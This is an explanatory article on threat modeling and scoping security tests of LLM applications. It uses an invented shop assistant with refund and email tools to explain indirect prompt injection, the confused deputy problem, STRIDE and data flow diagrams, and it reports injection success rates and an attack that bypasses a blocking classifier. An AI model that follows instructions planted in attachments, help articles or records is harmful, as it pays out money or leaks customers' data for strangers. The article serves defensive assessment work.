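# Threat Modeling and Scoping of AI Application Security Assessments

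## What is tested in an AI application

An AI application security assessment is a search for ways to misuse a software product that contains a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces, piece by piece, the text likely to follow. Before the search, the assessors do threat modeling, in which they work out what could go wrong, who could cause it and whom it would hurt. They also do scoping, in which they agree with the product's owner on what the testers may attack and where they must stop. Both require knowing the product's parts, of which the model is only one. AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, notes that familiar dangers such as stolen credentials still apply to the other parts.

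The shop assistant is an invented example of a common kind of AI application. It answers customers of an online shop with 40,000 accounts. It reads support tickets and their attachments, retrieves help articles, looks up accounts, issues refunds and sends email. Its refund function takes an amount of up to $500 and a destination account, and accepts 60 calls a minute. The shop builds and runs the assistant, so it is the application owner, but it rents the model from a model provider through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The assistant runs on computers that the shop rents in a public cloud. It uses one service credential for all customers, a key that identifies the assistant rather than the person it is serving, so every account lookup arrives under the same identity.

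### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. Before calling the model, the shop's software puts the message into a longer text, the context window, which holds everything the model receives for this one response. (Engineers also use the term for the maximum size of that text.) *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this text is assembled in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software supplies instructions, definitions of the available functions and some facts about the environment, then adds what the user typed.

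The shop's system prompt holds its standing instructions, which set out the assistant's job, its tone and the refund policy. A retrieval step then fetches relevant documents, here the help articles on broken goods. In the usual method, described in the survey *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), the software turns the question into a list of numbers, searches an index for the passages whose numbers are closest, and appends their text to the context. Applications may also have memory, which is text saved from earlier exchanges. A conversation needs some form of memory because each call to the model starts afresh. Codex resends the whole history at every turn, and its software replaces the history with a condensed version when it grows too long.

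The model responds to its input with either an answer for the customer or a request for a tool. A tool is a function that the surrounding software can run at the model's request, such as one that issues a refund. To request a refund, the model outputs a short structured message that names the refund tool and specifies an amount and an account. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a model provider's guide for developers, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application runs the tool, then sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's own output and the tool's result. The cycle repeats until the model outputs something other than a tool request.

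In the kettle example, the model might first request an account lookup. The software runs it and adds the customer's record to the context window. On the second pass the model requests a $40 refund, on the third an email, and on the fourth it produces the reply the customer reads. One customer message has led to four calls to the model, each with a longer text than the last.

The shop controls what happens between the model's request and the payment. Its software can check the amount and destination before paying, or it can run whatever the model outputs. The data a tool returns deserves as much attention, because it becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next request.

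An agent is an application in which the model chooses the tool calls and their order. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and several searches may take place before the application receives a response. A tester who can watch only the application's own code will not see those searches as they happen.

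Developers can connect each tool by hand or use a common standard. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented as a replacement for one-off integrations: a server offers data or tools, and an application connects to it as a client. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month. (That counts downloads, so it says little about how many applications are in use.)

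The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), defines what the client and server exchange. The client requests a list of tools and receives each tool's name, natural-language description and input schema. The list may change. A server can also attach annotations about how a tool behaves, which clients must treat as untrusted unless they trust the server. A connected server therefore adds its own text to the application, as well as its tools' results.

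The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. This suits a programmer watching an agent edit files better than it suits the shop assistant, where the human in the conversation is the customer asking for the money and has little reason to refuse.

### One sequence of tokens

Before the model processes the context window, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The refund policy, the complaint about the kettle and the text of an attachment all become part of one sequence of integers.

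*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) states this formally. Let *s* be the trusted instructions and *u* the untrusted content. The input is *x* = *s* ‖ *u*, the two joined end to end, and what the model processes is

*E*(*s* ‖ *u*) = (*E*(*x*₁), *E*(*x*₂), …, *E*(*x*ₙ)),

where *n* is the number of tokens and *E* is the embedding function, which turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The formalism gives every position a label, trusted or untrusted, but the label is not an input to *E*. At this first step, then, the token for "refund" yields the same vector whether the shop wrote it or a stranger did. Any difference in treatment has to come later, from what the model has learned to make of the surrounding tokens.

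Model providers try to teach models that difference by marking stretches of the sequence with role tags and training models to give some roles more authority than others. Bolin reports that OpenAI's API gives the most authority to system, followed by developer, user and assistant. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models' internal states reflect these tags. They trained classifiers on those states to detect the effect of each tag, then applied them to text whose style and tag disagreed. Style outweighed the tag, so text written like a user's message registered mostly as a user's message even when it was tagged as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

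The training does have some effect. In one test, all but one of the models ignored a plainly worded planted command at least 98% of the time, and newer models may do better. But a tag that depends on training only makes a model likely to ignore planted commands, and a security boundary has to hold against someone who is trying to get across it.

In SQL injection, text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the typed text to the database in a form it cannot execute. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no equivalent defence against prompt injection, because a model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. David C thinks there is a good chance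 that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as developers fixed SQL injection.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its writer had no right to give. In direct prompt injection, the writer is the user. For example, a customer of the shop might type a message meant to make the model ignore the refund policy and request a payment the policy forbids. People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, and the two overlap. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses "jailbreaking" to mean getting a model to break its safety policies, for instance by producing content it should refuse. Prompt injection also covers stealing data and misusing tools. The distinction matters for the shop because an improper refund need not involve any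 offensive or dangerous text, so a test that checks only for forbidden content would miss it.

In indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in something the model reads, and the attacker may never use the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that researchers had previously assumed the attacker was the person typing to the model. They showed that hidden text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user opened the page with the chat sidebar enabled. David C describes a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list web pages, emails, PDFs and support tickets among the possible carriers. The shop assistant reads support tickets, and its software copies the text of attachments into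 the context window. An instruction planted in an attachment then sits in the same sequence as the refund policy and could, within a few steps, lead the model to call a tool that pays out money.

The harm an attacker can do through the model depends on its tools. A model with no tools and no private data could at worst give a bad answer. David C advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the model's tools. He likens the model to a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf.

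### From threat model to test

A threat model is a written account of what in a system needs protecting, who might attack it, how, and with what result. The first step in Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* is to write down what the system does for the business and how users and other systems interact with it. The assessors then list the assets, meaning anything of value in the system. The shop's assets include the refund money, the account records and customers' trust in email that bears its name. Then the assessors draw how data moves between the parts, usually as a data flow diagram, and mark the trust boundaries.

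A trust boundary is a place where data or control passes between parts that the owner controls or trusts to different degrees, such as the line between the public internet and a private network. The system often needs to check who is making a call across the boundary and what that caller may do, and it may have to validate or block the data. An AI application has these ordinary boundaries and some less familiar ones, and Dehghantanha's survey identifies two. The first is where outside content enters the model's context. The second is where the model's output passes to anything that acts on it, and the survey recommends that engineers treat the model there as an "untrusted code generator". In the shop assistant, an attachment that leads to a refund crosses both.

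Microsoft asks that each written threat include the attacker, the preconditions, the action and the consequences. For example, if the shop's software copies attachment text into the context window, anyone who can open a ticket could cause the model to request a refund to an account they choose, and the shop would lose up to $500 each time. To test this threat, assessors would check whether attachment text reaches the model, whether a planted instruction ever changes which tool the model requests, and whether anything outside the model compares the destination account with the customer's own.

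A penetration test is an authorized attempt to answer such questions by attacking the system. The US standards institute NIST, in its catalogue of security controls as quoted by the consultancy Pivot Point Security (2018), describes testers first analysing the target with full knowledge of it, then identifying possible vulnerabilities, and finally testing whether an attacker could exploit them. The agreed scope defines which parts of the system and which threats the test covers, and how much inside knowledge the testers get. The rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before a test begins, limit what testers may do, to which systems and when.

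Scope should follow from the threat model, because a team can't plan to test an attack route it hasn't identified. AWS says it uses the threats its teams have documented to set the scope of penetration tests, which then check whether the defences against those threats are good enough. Bahmad (2026), in *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow*, describes a hypothetical team that tests a support bot's chat input thoroughly and scans its answers for secrets. Every test passes. After launch, someone with write access to the knowledge base adds a document with hidden instructions, and the bot reveals sensitive identifiers in reply to an ordinary question. Bahmad, who manages penetration testing at the security firm NVISO, calls the omission of retrieved documents from the test plan "a scoping gap".

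The case is hypothetical, and AWS is describing its own practice. Neither compares assessments that began with a threat model to those that did not, so the argument for threat modeling first rests on logic and professional experience. The logic is hard to fault, since a tester given only the shop assistant's chat window could spend a week on it and never open a ticket with an attachment.

### The model, the application and the infrastructure

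It helps to divide the product into three layers. The model layer is the trained model and the provider's service around it. The application layer turns that model into a shop assistant. It consists of the system prompt, the retrieval of help articles, the tools, and the code that assembles the context window and runs the tool calls. Both layers run on the infrastructure layer, which includes servers, networks, storage and the place where the shop keeps its service credential.

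A single incident can involve the model, the application and the cloud infrastructure. Testing the model shows whether a planted instruction changes its output, while testing the application shows whether a refund tool accepts a stranger's account. An attacker who copies the service credential from the cloud does not need the model at all. The severity of a weakness may also depend on a layer other than the one where it arises. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same string of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

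Part of the context window may come from the model provider, in which case an assessor who reads only the application owner's code will not see every word the model receives. In the arrangement Bolin describes, OpenAI's server sets the order of the first items in the prompt and controls the content of the system message, while the application supplies the tools and the developer's instructions.

The evidence on how to prepare such an assessment varies widely in kind and strength. One source is a theoretical argument about programs that hold authority on behalf of others. Method documents more often set out a procedure than test it. Vulnerability disclosures show that a particular attack worked on a particular product, but not how common the weakness is. Code audits and measurements give a better idea of how common weaknesses are in the software they sampled, and experiments can isolate the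 effect of a single choice, such as how much the testers know. Contract terms establish what a provider formally permits. Most of the information on what assessments cost and how long they take comes from the firms that sell them.

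## The theoretical argument: the language model as a confused deputy

The confused deputy problem predates language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) described an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, though he changed some details he considered inessential. A compiler destroyed the company's billing records by overwriting them, even though the code that did this was correct when it was written.

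The compiler was in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Hardy's team had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file named STAT in SYSX. To let the compiler update STAT no matter who ran it, the team gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX. The billing file, BILL, was also in that directory.

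One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open for writing. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that name didn't exist when programmers wrote the code, and some people might have legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse only BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler for each new one.

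Tymshare's engineers then added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using. That would have protected BILL, because the user had no right to write to it. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and the system protected other things besides files. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

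Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters". It had the user's authority because the user had started it, and the company's because of the license. When it asked to open a file, it gave only a name and didn't specify which authority to use. Security engineers call authority ambient when a program has it simply by running and the system applies it to whatever the program requests. A discussion on a software developers' forum, also titled *Confused Deputy*, says the problem occurs when the file's identifier doesn't carry the authority to use the file and the system implicitly uses the program's own permission.

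A capability removes both conditions. It is a reference that programs cannot forge, and it both identifies a resource and permits its holder to use it. With capabilities, Tymshare's compiler would have held one for STAT, and a user who wanted debugging output would have given it another for the output file. A user with no right to write to BILL would have had no such capability to give, and typing the file's name would have achieved nothing. The compiler would have used the STAT capability for statistics and the user's capability for debugging output, without having to check anyone's permissions.

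Hardy had a stake in this principle, since his company, Key Logic, had built an operating system on it. He reports that such systems were usually smaller than conventional ones. He also warns that adding capabilities on top of traditional permissions sometimes produced the disadvantages of both. That warning matters for an application like the shop assistant, which runs on ordinary cloud credentials.

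### The shop assistant as deputy

The parts of Hardy's story have counterparts in the shop.

| Element | Tymshare | The shop |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The model, with the software that runs its tool calls |
| Deputy's own authority | The license to write anywhere in SYSX | The service credential, which works for all 40,000 accounts |
| Caller | The user who ran the compiler | The customer, or anyone else whose text enters the context window |
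| Name without authority | A file name | An account number |
| Misdirected request | Write debugging output over BILL | Pay a refund into a stranger's account |

The case closest to Hardy's incident involves no prompt injection. Suppose a customer asks about an order and gives another customer's account number. The model requests a lookup on that number, and the service credential gives it access to the record. A careful model might notice the mismatch, but the account system can't, because every request reaches it under the same identity. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise states that a valid credential can give access to a system without establishing what its holder is allowed to do there, so security teams must verify on whose behalf an agent acts.

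Indirect prompt injection adds another party. At Tymshare, the culprit was the user who ran the compiler, whereas an attacker can plant instructions in a ticket's attachment without ever using the assistant.

Any text in the context window may influence which tool the model requests and with what values. The request doesn't show whose text led to it, and the software runs it with the assistant's authority. An assessor can therefore assume, as a working rule, that anyone who can write into the model's context may reach whatever the model can reach.

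Let *W* be everyone who can get text into the context window, and let *R* be everything the tools will do at the model's request after all the checks outside the model have run. The assessor assumes that each member of *W* can obtain all of *R*. The definition includes the checks because they make *R* smaller. If the payment code rejects every account except the one that paid for the order, then refunds to any other account are not in *R*, whatever the model outputs.

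For the shop, *W* includes every customer who can open a ticket, anyone who wrote a document those customers attach, and the staff who edit help articles. *R* includes looking up accounts, issuing refunds of up to $500, and sending email in the shop's name. For planning purposes, then, any stranger who opens an account can send email as the shop.

Designers can apply the rule in reverse. David C relays a suggestion from an online exchange between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. When the assistant opened a customer's ticket, it would be able to see and do only what that customer could. If the context holds text from several parties, the cautious reading is that the model should keep only the privileges they all share.

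### Three failures, and what capabilities do about each

The reachability rule treats everything a manipulated model might do as one danger. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways it can arise. They compare an agent to a compiler, since it translates what a person wants into operations a machine carries out, and they ask what would make the translation faithful. In their account, untrusted content can make it unfaithful through attribution confusion, data flow violation or judgment manipulation.

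In attribution confusion, the agent mistakes an instruction inside untrusted data for one from its user, as when an attachment triggers a refund. Capabilities wouldn't prevent the mistake, but they would limit its consequences. Suppose that when a customer logs in, the shop's software gives the assistant a capability to refund that customer's order to the card that paid for it. A planted instruction could still cause an undeserved refund, but the money couldn't go to a stranger. This works only if the software grants just the capabilities the conversation needs. If the assistant held a refund capability for every account and the model picked one, an attacker could influence the choice, and the shop would have the same problem Tymshare had.

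A data flow violation occurs when data from one tool call ends up in another where it doesn't belong. This can happen even when every call fits the user's purpose. In an example from Qu and colleagues, an agent retrieves a private budget for one user, keeps it in memory and later includes it in an answer to someone else. In the shop, an email might go to the right customer about the right order but contain another customer's address. A capability to send email controls whether the assistant may send it, and perhaps to whom, but not what the email contains. To control the contents, the software has to mark sensitive data when a tool reads it, keep the mark attached as the data moves, and block any call that would send the data somewhere unauthorized. Narrow capabilities still help, because an assistant that can open only one customer's record has less data to leak.

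Judgment manipulation needs no planted command. The content biases a decision that the agent has to make. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted data the agent must read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) its decision. Now add some text δ that makes no difference to the correct answer, such as a sentence of self-praise in a scientific paper that the agent is reviewing. The agent has judgment integrity if, for every such δ,

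*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where ⊕ stands for inserting the text into the data. A covering letter that describes the customer as a prominent reviewer of kitchen goods doesn't make the kettle any more broken. If the letter nonetheless tips the assistant towards a refund, the money goes to the right card, within the limit, through a tool the assistant may use. Capabilities do nothing about this, because nobody has exceeded a permission. Nor can the software simply keep customers' letters out of the context window, since they are part of the evidence.

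Qu and colleagues reach a similar verdict on existing defences. They rate CaMeL, a design that fixes the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone and tracks where data goes, as fully preventing attribution confusion and data flow violations. They find that it leaves judgment unprotected. It also has a price, because an agent that must plan before it reads untrusted content can't do tasks in which the content determines the next step, and someone has to write a policy for every tool. The ratings rest on an analysis of how each defence works, and the team ran no attacks of its own. (They also discuss a fourth problem, tools that are themselves malicious.)

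Their standard assumes that users are honest, and the shop can't rely on that. An action passes their test for instructions if it traces back to an authenticated user, so a refund would pass even if the logged-in customer who demanded it wasn't owed the money. A design like CaMeL protects users from other people's text, but the shop also needs checks on the refund itself to protect against its own users.

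### Two rules of thumb

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a quicker test for developers who won't work through an analysis like this before connecting a tool. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker's text can instruct the model to fetch the private data and send it out through a tool, or even through a link for the user to click. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack, and Willison (2026) considers the way out generally the easiest to remove. He approves of Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests, because the limits don't depend on a model's judgment.

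The shop assistant has all three ingredients of the trifecta in its account records, tickets and email tool. If the shop removed the records and the email tool, leaving only the tickets and the refund tool, the trifecta would be gone, but an attachment could still get the assistant to send $500 to a stranger. Willison, who proposed the trifecta, acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that it covers only data theft.

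Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) closes that gap by counting changes as well as leaks. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. The shop assistant has all three. The customer can hardly be the one who approves, so the shop's staff would have to.

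Willison liked the rule but objected that [A] and [C] can do harm together without [B], a combination that Meta's diagram had labelled "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, for instance inside an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading resolves the objection, but it depends heavily on what counts as "sensitive", which an assessor still has to work out for each system.

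The rule also misses judgment manipulation. Suppose the shop removes [C], so the assistant reads tickets and records but only recommends refunds to a clerk, who pays them. This design satisfies the rule, but a misleading letter could still produce a bad recommendation, which the clerk might approve without much thought.

Meta itself warns that users may confirm actions blindly. Willison reports a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, with 1,053 paid testers of its programming agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Approving commands in a coding session isn't the same as approving refunds, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated alternative. Even so, the result casts doubt on any design whose last safeguard is a person clicking "approve".

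### Where the analogy breaks down

Hardy's compiler ran fixed code. Given the same file name and permissions, it always did the same thing, so once the engineers understood the flaw, they could identify the requests that triggered it and design a system that ruled them all out. A language model's output depends on the wording of everything in its context, and an attacker can keep rewording an instruction indefinitely. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix the classical problem, but on this view they can only make attacks on a language model less likely and less damaging. Filters that block known phrases offer little protection, since an attacker can rephrase the instruction. If an organization can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the task.

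Part of Hardy's remedy fails for the same reason. He could rely on the compiler to use the STAT capability for statistics and the user's capability for debugging because programmers had written it to do so. Nobody can write an equivalent line of code into a model, so the code that decides which authority applies to which request has to be outside the model, where its behaviour doesn't depend on the wording of a support ticket. The account of how the harm happened at Tymshare still applies, in that a system grants a request on the deputy's authority without regard to who is behind it.

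Experts differ on how permanent the weakness is. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, goes further than David C and calls prevention impossible in the general case, while noting rapid progress in specific ones. A commenter on the post disputed that anyone had proved this and suggested that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted tokens apart. The objection seems fair because the argument from a single sequence of tokens concerns models as companies build them now. Even if prevention is possible, the reachability rule holds as long as an assessor can't count on the model to refuse every time.

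### Models that are harder to inject

If models refuse nearly every time, though, an assessor might reasonably spend the week on something else. Attack success rates have fallen a long way. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study that Willison summarizes, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could keep adapting, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. By July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic was calling Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

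Anthropic supports this in the model's system card, its published report on testing. One benchmark uses 1,130 indirect attacks chosen because they worked well across different models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on the same benchmark.

Attackers who adapt do better than those averages suggest. In another test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, here about 67%, and the attacker would have succeeded in roughly 27 scenarios. The lower count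 suggests that the weakness is concentrated in certain tasks. The shop therefore can't determine from an average across 40 scenarios whether issuing refunds is one of those tasks.

The best results also depend on safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's probes inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and they reduced the number of coding scenarios in which attacks succeeded from 13 to 4. In web browsing tests, attackers succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios against Opus 5 alone, and in none when Anthropic turned on auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* notes that the zero holds only with auto mode on. This gives some support to the confused deputy argument for checking the action rather than trusting the deputy, although a classifier can also make mistakes.

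Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts on recent Claude models running auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Within weeks, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. The two findings are compatible because an attacker needs only one attack that works, and a product that withstands every attack in a test set can still fall to one that nobody had thought of.

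The risk also depends heavily on which model the application owner rents. On the benchmark where Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time, Anthropic measured failure rates of 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for the smaller Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against direct injection but higher ones when the attack arrived through tools and outside content, which is how it would reach the shop.

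A stronger model is a good reason to lower the estimated likelihood of an attack, but not to leave the refund tool out of the assessment. The tool accepts the same accounts whichever model requests the payment, and these tests don't measure whether a flattering letter can sway a decision or whether a customer can look up someone else's order.

### Likelihood and cost

The theory lets the shop calculate the most it could lose. At $500 a refund and 60 calls a minute, a manipulated assistant could pay out $30,000 a minute. The expected loss depends on how many people try, how often they succeed and how soon someone at the shop notices, none of which can be derived from Hardy's argument or the reachability rule.

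Test results don't supply the missing numbers either. Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system and risk detection with each attempt. That would make the test rates too high. But the shop has its own tools and instructions, which those tests did not include and which could be easier to exploit.

The historical record doesn't help much either. In September 2025 Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars through prompt injection. That remark is more than a year old, and it doesn't cover smaller or unnoticed thefts. David C advises application owners to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed calls may give early warning. The shop could also use these logs to count roughly how often people try,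 which it can't work out from the design of its software.

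## Drawing the system map: methods and how far they have been tested

To apply the reachability rule, assessors need a list of everyone who can get text into the context window and a list of everything the tools will do when the model calls them. They compile both from a map of the system, usually a data flow diagram. The diagram has only four kinds of element: outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows of data between them. Lines across the flows mark the trust boundaries.

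### Four questions

Much threat modeling follows four questions that AWS credits to Adam Shostack, a security consultant. The first is "What are we working on?", and the assessors answer it by drawing the system map.

They start by listing the system's components and the outside parties that interact with it. The shop's outside parties are its customers, the people who wrote the documents those customers attach, the staff who edit help articles, the model provider, and anyone who receives the assistant's email. The processes are the code that assembles the context window, the model, and the code that runs the tools. The data stores hold tickets with their attachments, help articles, account records, and the service credential.

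Next, the assessors draw the data flows. AWS advises tracing the important data from request to response and describing what happens at every hop. It helps to label each arrow with what it carries, since a specific label like "attachment text" prompts questions that "data" doesn't. The assessors then mark the trust boundaries that the arrows cross.

A diagram leaves a lot out, so the assessors also write down their assumptions. AWS particularly emphasizes assumptions about how people will use the system and how the model will authenticate when it needs data held elsewhere. The shop might record that only staff can edit help articles, that the assistant remembers nothing from one conversation to the next, and that the provider runs no tools on its own servers. The assessors can check each assumption, and if they find that a supplier can also edit help articles, they need to add another outside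 party and another flow to the map.

At each boundary crossing, the assessors then ask, "What can go wrong?" AWS's pattern for recording each answer adds the affected asset to the items in Microsoft's pattern. In the example of the customer who gives someone else's account number, that asset is the account data.

The next question is "What are we going to do about it?" For each threat, AWS wants at least one control that prevents it and one that detects it. Here the account system could refuse any record that doesn't belong to the logged-in customer, and the shop could raise an alert when a single conversation involves several accounts.

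The last question, "Did we do a good enough job?", applies to the controls, which a penetration test checks, and to the modeling itself. For the modeling, AWS suggests that the team review how the exercise went and agree on what will reopen the threat model, such as a feature that changes the data flows or the way users log in. Giving the shop assistant a new tool would be one such change.

### STRIDE

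It is hard to answer "What can go wrong?" from a blank page. STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that came out of Microsoft, gives assessors somewhere to start. The name is an acronym:

- **Spoofing** is pretending to be someone else, as when a thief logs in with a customer's password.
- **Tampering** is changing data without permission, such as the refund policy in a help article.
- **Repudiation** is denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. The shop's single service credential makes this easier, because the account system can't record which customer was behind a lookup.
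- **Information disclosure** is showing data to someone who shouldn't see it.
- **Denial of service** is making the system unavailable, for instance by flooding it with long tickets.
- **Elevation of privilege** is gaining rights one doesn't have. A customer who gets the assistant to pay a refund that the customer could never have issued has done this.

In the STRIDE-per-element variant, assessors check each element of the diagram against only the categories that normally apply to it. They check outside parties for spoofing and repudiation, because an outside party may be an impostor or may deny having done something. They check data flows for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and data stores for the same three plus repudiation, since a store may hold the logs. They check processes for all six categories.

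In the 2025 case study *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi applied this variant to a design for an assistant that answers patients and doctors. Their diagram has 5 outside parties, 33 data flows, 7 processes, 4 stores and 8 trust boundaries. They identified prompt injection in two places, the flow from the user to the web application and the model itself, and classed it as tampering in both. An input filter might catch it on the flow, and fine-tuning (further training) might make it less likely to succeed in the model. Security engineers are responsible for the filter and data scientists for the fine-tuning, and Nagaraja and Bahsi note that the two groups often work separately.

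### Where to draw the model

Most parts of the shop assistant have an obvious place on the diagram, but the model doesn't. In the convention that Nagaraja and Bahsi describe, analysts generally skip components inside a trust boundary and examine every flow that crosses one, so placing the model inside or outside a boundary changes which flows they check.

Suppose the assessors treat the model as trusted and draw it inside the same boundary as the refund code. The model's refund request then crosses no boundary, so they don't check whether an attachment could have influenced it. They would still look for attacks on the model itself, such as someone replacing it or editing the system prompt.

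Dehghantanha's survey places the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the system prompt in the trusted computing base, the parts whose compromise would undermine the security of the whole system. The survey also calls the model an untrusted code generator. These positions are compatible because they use "trust" in different senses. The shop has to rely on the model being the one it chose, unaltered, but not on the model's output being safe to act on.

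Nakrani describes the model as "an untrusted interpreter sitting inside your trust boundary". This leads to a middle position, in which the diagram shows the model inside the shop's system but with its own boundary. Attachment text crosses that boundary on the way in and tool requests on the way out, so the assessors examine both.

Since the shop rents its model, it could also draw the model outside its own system, as another company's system. Nagaraja and Bahsi adapted a design that used a model through an API, but they chose to run a pre-trained model on their own infrastructure and drew it as a process. They write that if they had kept the API, they would have drawn the model as an outside party and looked mainly at spoofing and repudiation. For example, an attacker might set up a false endpoint that poses as the provider. Drawing the model as a data store would have given four threat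 categories, without spoofing or elevation of privilege.

If assessors draw the model outside the system boundary, they may leave its problems to the provider. Nagaraja and Bahsi did this with the repository that supplied their model, leaving tampering and three other threat categories to service agreements. If the shop did the same with its rented model, it might overlook indirect prompt injection, even though the shop's own software puts the attachment into the context window.

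| The model's place on the map | Threats it brings out in the shop | Threats it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted component inside the boundary | Someone replaces the model or edits the system prompt | An attachment leads to a refund request, which the software runs unchecked |
| Untrusted interpreter inside the boundary | Planted instructions on the way in, unsafe tool requests on the way out | A false endpoint poses as the provider; customers' data leaves the shop |
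| Outside party | False endpoints, a stolen API key, data leaving the shop, unsafe requests coming back | Text from several sources mixes in the context window before it leaves |

The shop's assessors can avoid all of these blind spots by drawing the model as a process inside its own boundary and labeling that boundary with the provider's name. They then consider all six STRIDE categories for the model and examine the flows in both directions, including the data that leaves the shop.

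A written assumption can hide a threat as effectively as a misplaced boundary can. Nagaraja and Bahsi assumed that the model's outputs were trustworthy, so they excluded overreliance, the danger that people act on wrong answers. This is a significant omission because the system advises patients and doctors.

### The shop assistant's map

With the model placed this way, the main flows look like this. A complete account of inputs and permissions would need more rows.

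| Flow | Boundary it crosses | What can go wrong | STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message to the shop's software | Public internet to shop | A thief writes from a customer's account; a flood of messages exhausts the service | Spoofing; denial of service |
| Attachment text into the context window | Outside content to model input | Planted instructions change which tool the model requests | Tampering |
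| Help article into the context window | Staff content to model input | Someone with editing rights changes the refund policy that the model reads | Tampering |
| Context window to the provider | Shop to provider | A false endpoint receives customers' records | Spoofing; information disclosure |
| Tool request to the shop's software | Model output to code that acts on it | The software runs a request the customer had no right to make | Elevation of privilege |
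| Account lookup | Assistant to account system | The service credential opens another customer's record | Information disclosure |
| Account record into the context window | Stored data to model input | Text that a customer typed into the record contains instructions | Tampering |
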